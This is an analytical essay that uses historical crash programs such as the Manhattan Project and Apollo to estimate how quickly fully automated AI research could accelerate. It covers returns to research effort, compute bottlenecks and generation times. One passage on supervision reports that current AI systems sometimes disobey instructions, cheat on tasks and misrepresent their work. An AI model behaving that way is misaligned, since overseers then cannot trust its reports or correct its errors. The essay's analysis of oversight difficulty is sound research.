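### Which hypotheses the record can reject

Effort must make some difference, at least for goals like these. If it made none (λ = 0), the United States would still have tested a bomb in July 1945 on a budget too small to pay for a single production plant, and would still have landed on the Moon in July 1969 with a fifth of Apollo's peak engineering staff.

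A λ far above 1 also fits the Manhattan Project poorly. If λ were 1.40, the average that Chan and colleagues use for AI software, a program with 50 times the effort of a slow one would need only about a fifth of the total labor. Yet more than half of the Manhattan Project's money went to plants that the first explosion did not need, and a slower program could have avoided much of that cost. Apollo doesn't offer similar evidence, because the 1960 panel expected a later landing to cost more than Apollo eventually did.

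The disappointing programs rule out little, because their surges were too small for failure to contradict even a λ of 1.

We also can't tell from the record which kind of diminishing returns applied. The next table compares the speed-ups, taken at face value, with three models. The logarithmic model comes from a note in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*.

| Speed-up | Solar panels (k = 3) | Apollo (k = 3.85) | Vaccine (k = 10) | Radar (k = 20) | Bomb (k = 50) |
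|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant λ of 0.35 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 2.2 | 2.9 | 3.9 |
| Logarithmic | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.7 | 3.2 | 3.9 |
| A fifth of the time in serial steps | 2.1 | 2.5 | 3.6 | 4.2 | 4.6 |
| Estimated range | 1.5–2.2 | 1.24–4.7 | 2–4.4 | 2–5 | 2.1–5.0 |

All three models stay within the estimated range for every episode. The implied λ tends to be lowest where k is largest, as the logarithmic and serial-step models predict. But overstated values of k would produce the same pattern even if returns to research were not diminishing. Dated results from several stages of one program could distinguish the two explanations, but the bomb program has only one, the first test.

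## How far does automated AI research resemble a crash program?

A λ between 0.15 and 0.41 fits all five of the crash programs with usable figures. But those programs employed people, bought new equipment as they hired, and wound down once they reached a goal. A company that automated its AI research would have AI systems for staff, roughly the same computers as before, and no obvious stopping point. Some of these differences would tend to make progress faster than in the old programs, and others would tend to make it slower.

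### The size of the jump

Chan and colleagues estimate the workforce from tokens, the word fragments in which AI systems read and write. OpenAI has enough computers to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. On a benchmark of AI research tasks, models produced an average of 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which Chan and colleagues treat as one researcher's working day:

10^13 tokens a day / (5 × 10^5 tokens per researcher-day) = 2 × 10^7 researchers

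The estimate ranges from 2 million researchers, if a day's work takes 5 million tokens, to 200 million, if it takes 50,000. Leading companies employ thousands of researchers. Taking 5,000 as a round number gives an input factor k of 4,000, with a range of 400 to 40,000. Apollo's k was about five at its peak, and the Manhattan Project's was probably between 50 and a few hundred if we count only research.

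The larger jump would tend to make progress faster, but how much faster depends on the exponent λ. At k = 4,000, progress speeds up 3.5-fold if λ is 0.15, 30-fold if it is 0.41 and 500-fold if it is 0.75.

The jump may also be smaller or slower than the calculation implies. The method comes from Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy*, which describes its estimate as speculative and covers only tasks that AI can already do. Chan and colleagues assume that expert-level systems will cost no more to run than today's. They also count all of OpenAI's capacity, much of which serves customers. A company that gave a tenth of that capacity to research would have 2 million researchers instead of 20 million.

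Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, whose Forethought report gave the example of AI researchers writing papers, consider a less favorable start. The first systems to match human experts might need thousands of seconds of computation for every second of an expert's thought. Ten million of these systems would do the work of only a few thousand people, and k would be close to 1. Research effort would then grow as running costs fell. The price of a given level of AI performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task, though cheaper hardware explains part of the decline. At those rates, a hundredfold expansion would take between eight months and two years, still at least as abrupt as the wartime programs.

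### More researchers, the same computers

The Manhattan Project built factories, and NASA built test stands and launch pads, while they hired scientists and engineers. In a software-driven surge, by contrast, the number of researchers would grow by a factor of thousands while the computing power for their experiments stayed almost the same.

How much this matters depends on how well researchers can replace computing, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). If wages rise 1% relative to the price of computing, a company that minimizes its costs will use σ% more computing per employee. If σ is above 1, abundant labor can largely replace scarce computing, but if it is below 1, the shortage of computing limits what additional researchers can achieve.

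Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out what fully automated research would need for explosive growth in each case. In the notation of the research production function:

- If σ is above 1, λ must exceed β, which is the usual condition that r is above 1.
- If σ is exactly 1, λ multiplied by labor's share of research must exceed β.
- If σ is below 1, β must be negative, so ideas would have to get easier to find.

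They consider the last condition fairly implausible, since it would allow an explosion even with a constant number of human researchers.

The estimate of σ uses 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that period, computing became much cheaper relative to staff, and the companies used far more of it per employee. In the baseline estimate, which measures computing directly, σ is 2.58 (standard error 0.34), so researchers can readily replace computing.

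The other version assumes that useful experiments must grow along with the models that companies sell. It replaces computing with the number of experiments a company can run near the size of its largest models. Each of these experiments became more expensive relative to staff, and σ is estimated at −0.10 (standard error 0.18). σ cannot be negative in the theory, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

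The table shows how far apart these results are if computing accounts for two thirds of research costs at the start, as in Ho and Whitfill's estimate for OpenAI, and then only labor rises, by a factor of 4,000.

| σ | Growth in research effort |
|---|---|
| 2.58 (baseline estimate) | 680-fold |
| 1 | 16-fold |
| 0.5 | 1.5-fold |
| 0 (close to the frontier-experiments estimate) | None |

If computing also rose 4,000-fold, research effort would rise 4,000-fold in every row. Crash programs expanded people and equipment together, so their results would have looked much the same whatever σ was in their fields. We therefore can't use them to choose between the rows.

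The company data can't settle the question either. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research computing, so they assumed, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024, that it was always a third of the computing used for training. This assumption keeps the number of large experiments constant, so they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong. Their staff numbers also include people who don't do research.

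AI researchers seem to expect less trouble from scarce computing. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) cites interviews in which they said they would progress 40% more slowly with a tenth of the computing. By contrast, with σ at 1 and computing's share at two thirds, the same cut would reduce research effort by 78%. But the researchers were guessing about a cut that nobody had tried.

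Eth and Davidson suggest that researchers could get around a shortage by choosing experiments more carefully, stopping them as soon as the result is clear, or running smaller ones. OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth as much computing. In Whitfill and Wu's second version, though, the ability to learn from small experiments changes the condition for an explosion only if AI systems keep getting better at it.

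A fixed supply of computing would tend to make automated AI research progress more slowly than a crash program with the same growth in staff. The slowdown would be smaller in practice, because AI companies will probably keep buying computers during the surge.

### Copies instead of recruits

Copies of an AI system don't resign, and a new copy knows everything the original knew. Trammell notes that it can also start with the same working context and read the other copies' code and experiment logs, so it doesn't need years of education or weeks of onboarding. Trammell expects this to allow a large one-time jump in how many researchers can usefully work together.

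Automated research also mostly avoids the other drawbacks of rapid hiring. Adding copies on existing machines doesn't raise salaries, and the last copy is as capable as the first. These differences all favor faster progress.

AI researchers could also work faster, which no crash program could arrange for its scientists. Forethought imagines a company that replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each working at 30 times human speed, so that total labor rises 900-fold. Its simple model treats the two changes differently. Labor's share of software progress is 0.5 and λ is 0.6, but λ applies only to the number of researchers, since a faster researcher doesn't get in anyone's way:

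30 times as many researchers: 30^(0.5 × 0.6) = 2.8

30 times the speed: 30^0.5 = 5.5

Together, the greater number of researchers and their faster work make software progress about 15 times as fast. Replacing 0.6 with the 0.15 to 0.41 that fits the crash programs lowers this speedup only to between 7 and 11 times, because most of the gain comes from faster work. The historical record is therefore of limited use for a surge in which researchers work faster as well as in greater numbers. After considering surveys and other estimates, Forethought settled on a speedup of 2 to 32 times, with a median of 8.

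The main disadvantage of copies is that they share blind spots. In Trammell's example, a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. Fermi's team overlooked fission in 1934, and a thousand more Fermis might have missed it too. Trammell expects developers could eventually make AI teams more varied than human ones, but today's copies are much less varied, which tends to slow progress.

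More researchers may not make up for a lack of ability either. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, points out that the standard formula implies, oddly, that a large enough group of first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. If that is wrong, 20 million mediocre systems could contribute less than the token calculation suggests.

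Somebody also has to check the work. In 1965, NASA had one civil servant for every eleven contractor employees. If 5,000 people supervised 20 million AI researchers, each person would be responsible for 4,000. According to Chan and colleagues, current systems sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks and misrepresent what they have done. Companies would have to rely on AI systems to supervise other AI systems, and nobody yet knows how to do that reliably. Careful supervision would slow the surge, but without it errors could accumulate.

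### The tasks left to people

A crash program hires people who can learn whatever the project needs. AI systems, by contrast, automate some research tasks before others, and the tasks they can't yet do may slow the whole project.

Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, models this by treating research as a large set of tasks. The pace of progress depends on an average of the output of all the tasks:

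pace of progress ∝ (average of r^θ)^(1/θ)

Here r is the output of a single task, not the returns to research, and θ (theta) determines how much the weakest tasks count. At θ = 1 the formula gives an ordinary average, which can rise without limit even if only a few tasks improve. At θ = −1 it gives the harmonic mean, in which low values dominate. If two equally important tasks both start at 1 and one becomes infinitely productive, the harmonic mean rises only to 2.

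Suppose machines of all kinds account for a third of research spending, θ is −1, and the machines become infinitely productive. Progress then becomes 2.25 times as fast. If the laboratory couldn't move its money, progress would be only 1.5 times as fast, as in Amdahl's law. But the laboratory no longer has to spend anything on the machines' tasks, so it can spend 50% more on the human ones, which speeds up progress by another factor of 1.5.

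The limit rises steeply if AI also takes over work that people do now:

| Share of today's human tasks still left to people | Maximum speed-up |
|---|---|
| 100% | 2.25 |
| 75% | 4 |
| 50% | 9 |
| 10% | 225 |

A tenfold acceleration requires AI to take over at least about half of the human tasks, however intelligent it becomes. AI may also be unable to do many of the machine tasks, since intelligence does not improve a telescope or a particle accelerator. If AI perfected only half of the machine tasks and none of the human ones, progress would be just 44% faster.

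Jones takes θ = −1 from an earlier study with Mohammad Ahmadpoor, which estimated θ for hundreds of scientific and technical fields and found a median of about −1. That study looked at differences between the people in a team, not between people and machines. As further support, Jones notes that a computer can do the calculations for a large statistical analysis in a minute, when they would take an economist a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not advanced at anything like that rate.

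These bottlenecks suggest slower progress, but AI research may have fewer of them than most fields. Jones names software design and pure mathematics as areas where superintelligence could speed up progress enormously, because nearly all the work is thinking. How well this describes AI research depends largely on whether software design includes running experiments. A θ of −1 corresponds to a σ of 0.5 between labor and computing, and the earlier table shows that at this value unlimited labor raises research effort by only 50%.

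Tadepalli models whether automation could advance fast enough to overcome the bottlenecks. In the model, an explosion requires AI to improve quickly in both capability, the share of research tasks it can do, and efficiency, the research it produces per unit of computing. Without enough growth in capability, the tasks left to humans would hold back progress, and without enough growth in efficiency, the same computers would be spread ever more thinly over more tasks. Each requirement has its own version of r, which must exceed 1. Recent trends give 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, both very uncertain, and 49% of the simulations end in an explosion. The model leaves out any shortage of computing for experiments, which would make an explosion less likely if it mattered.

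*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) also finds that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if automation spreads quickly enough. Its model covers the whole economy, where research in one sector helps the others and higher output pays for more research. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and 5% of the work in other sectors leads to infinite growth within six years.

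### A workforce that grows with its own results

Better AI software adds scientists to the program that built it, which favors faster progress. None of the crash programs had anything comparable, since building a bomb or a Moon rocket did not give the program more scientists.

In the calculation by Chan and colleagues, where λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, each doubling of software quality makes progress 2^0.39, or 1.31, times as fast, so the next doubling takes 76% as long. If the first doubling takes four and a half months, about the recent pace, nine take 17 months, and progress is then more than ten times as fast as at the start. This acceleration doesn't require a sudden jump in the workforce at the beginning, though such a jump would shorten every doubling.

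Eth and Davidson estimate that r is between 1 and 4, or between 0.5 and 2 if computing power stays fixed. Suppose r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month. Each further doubling takes 35% longer than the last, so the first five doublings take 300 days and leave the software 32 times as good. Progress comes in a burst and then slows, much as the standard model predicts for a permanent increase in research effort. Eth and Davidson think this gain would roughly match a year of today's progress from software and hardware combined, but in systems that could already do all AI research.

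Forethought's simulations start with a median r of 1.2, which falls toward zero as software approaches its limits. They give about a 60% chance that software alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into one, and a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. These results depend heavily on a guess about how far off the limits are. The simulations also assume that nobody pauses for safety and that earlier AI systems have not already found the easiest improvements.

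### What the research aims at

It was easy to tell whether Apollo had met its goal of landing people on the Moon. AI research has many goals that are nearly as clear, such as training a model to a given accuracy with less computing, and programs can check the results within minutes or hours. Clear goals and quick checks favor faster progress than in cancer research, where a trial can take years.

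Nobody has a specification for a system that surpasses people at everything. Much recent progress comes from training on problems whose answers a computer can check, and Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, warns that progress may level off where no such check exists. One popular measure, METR's time horizon, is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system completes with 50% success. Ord points out that a system with an infinite time horizon would be perfectly reliable at routine professional computer tasks, but might still lack creativity or the ability to learn from few examples. Apollo likewise reached its goal without making industry much more productive.

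### How long each round takes

Ord focuses on what he calls the generation time, the time it takes to get from one AI system to its improved successor. The standard formula treats improvement as continuous, but a company has to finish a new system before it can use it. If every generation takes some minimum time, only a limited number fit into a year. Each adds a finite amount, so technology can't become infinite in a finite time, however large those amounts are.

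Reaching infinity requires the rounds to shorten so quickly that an endless series of them fits into a limited period. Rounds of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 of a year and so on would all finish within a year, but the total length of rounds of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on grows without limit.

A minimum doubling time greatly changes the result of Eth and Davidson's example of AI researchers writing papers. In the example, the first doubling takes two months and each later one takes three quarters as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into eight months. If no doubling can take less than a month, the company completes only six in that time, which makes its software 64 times as efficient. After that, efficiency doubles every month, or grows about 4,000-fold a year. That is still extremely fast, but the doublings are no longer getting faster.

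Ord thinks it plausible that growth would speed up as AI systems replaced people and shortened the rounds of improvement, continue at a high constant rate once the rounds could get no shorter, and level off near some limit. A round takes decades if it involves designing the next generation of chipmaking machines, takes months if it improves initial training, and can take seconds if it improves only the software around a finished model. Ord expects the fastest rounds to run out of improvements soon, because they change so little of the system.

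Training runs of three months or more set the most obvious minimum on how long AI progress takes, though Eth and Davidson think companies could shorten them. With a 30-fold gain in training efficiency, for example, a company could train a model in a third of the time and use the remaining tenfold gain to improve it. It could also improve finished models without retraining them from scratch.

Crash programs also had minimum times, such as the fixed waits in Moderna's vaccine trials. But they went through their slowest sequence of steps only once, while automated AI research would repeat its sequence with every generation of AI. This suggests slower growth than the continuous formula predicts, though growth could still be fast. Even a steady tenfold speed-up would bring a decade of progress every year, which Ord thinks could be dangerous.

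### Three readings of the record

Eth and Davidson think a software intelligence explosion is "at least decently likely" if computing stays fixed and people don't prevent it. They want AI companies to report their software progress to trusted outsiders and test whether new models can automate research. They also want companies to agree not to exceed a set pace, perhaps five times the recent one, until they have strong security and outside oversight.

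The crash programs support Eth and Davidson's view that determined organizations find ways around delays, for example by building plants before the research was finished or overlapping vaccine trials. But those organizations could buy extra hardware to save time, which a company with a fixed amount of computing power could not do. The programs also don't test Eth and Davidson's central claim that r is above 1, because none of them fed its results back into its own workforce.

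Trammell expects automated research to produce a technological explosion eventually, but thinks its timing may depend on how fast people and AI systems learn to divide up research and combine the results. The best historical support for this view is the contrast between the RECOVERY trial and the many small COVID-19 trials, along with NASA's all-up testing. But no historian has shown that a crash program kept growing after extra people had stopped being useful, and nobody has measured how fast the limit on useful staff rises. AI copies may also be so much easier to coordinate than people that we could learn little about them from a limit found for people.

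Jones thinks that AI must take over a large share of a field's research tasks before it can transform the field, and that this share matters more than excelling at a few tasks. The bomb project fits this view well. In mid-1944, a few unsolved problems at its plants held up the bomb despite enormous spending. But the crash programs could send more people and money to almost any task that fell behind. None multiplied one kind of input by thousands while leaving another nearly unchanged, so we can't use them to estimate how severe the bottleneck would be if AI labor became abundant and computing did not.
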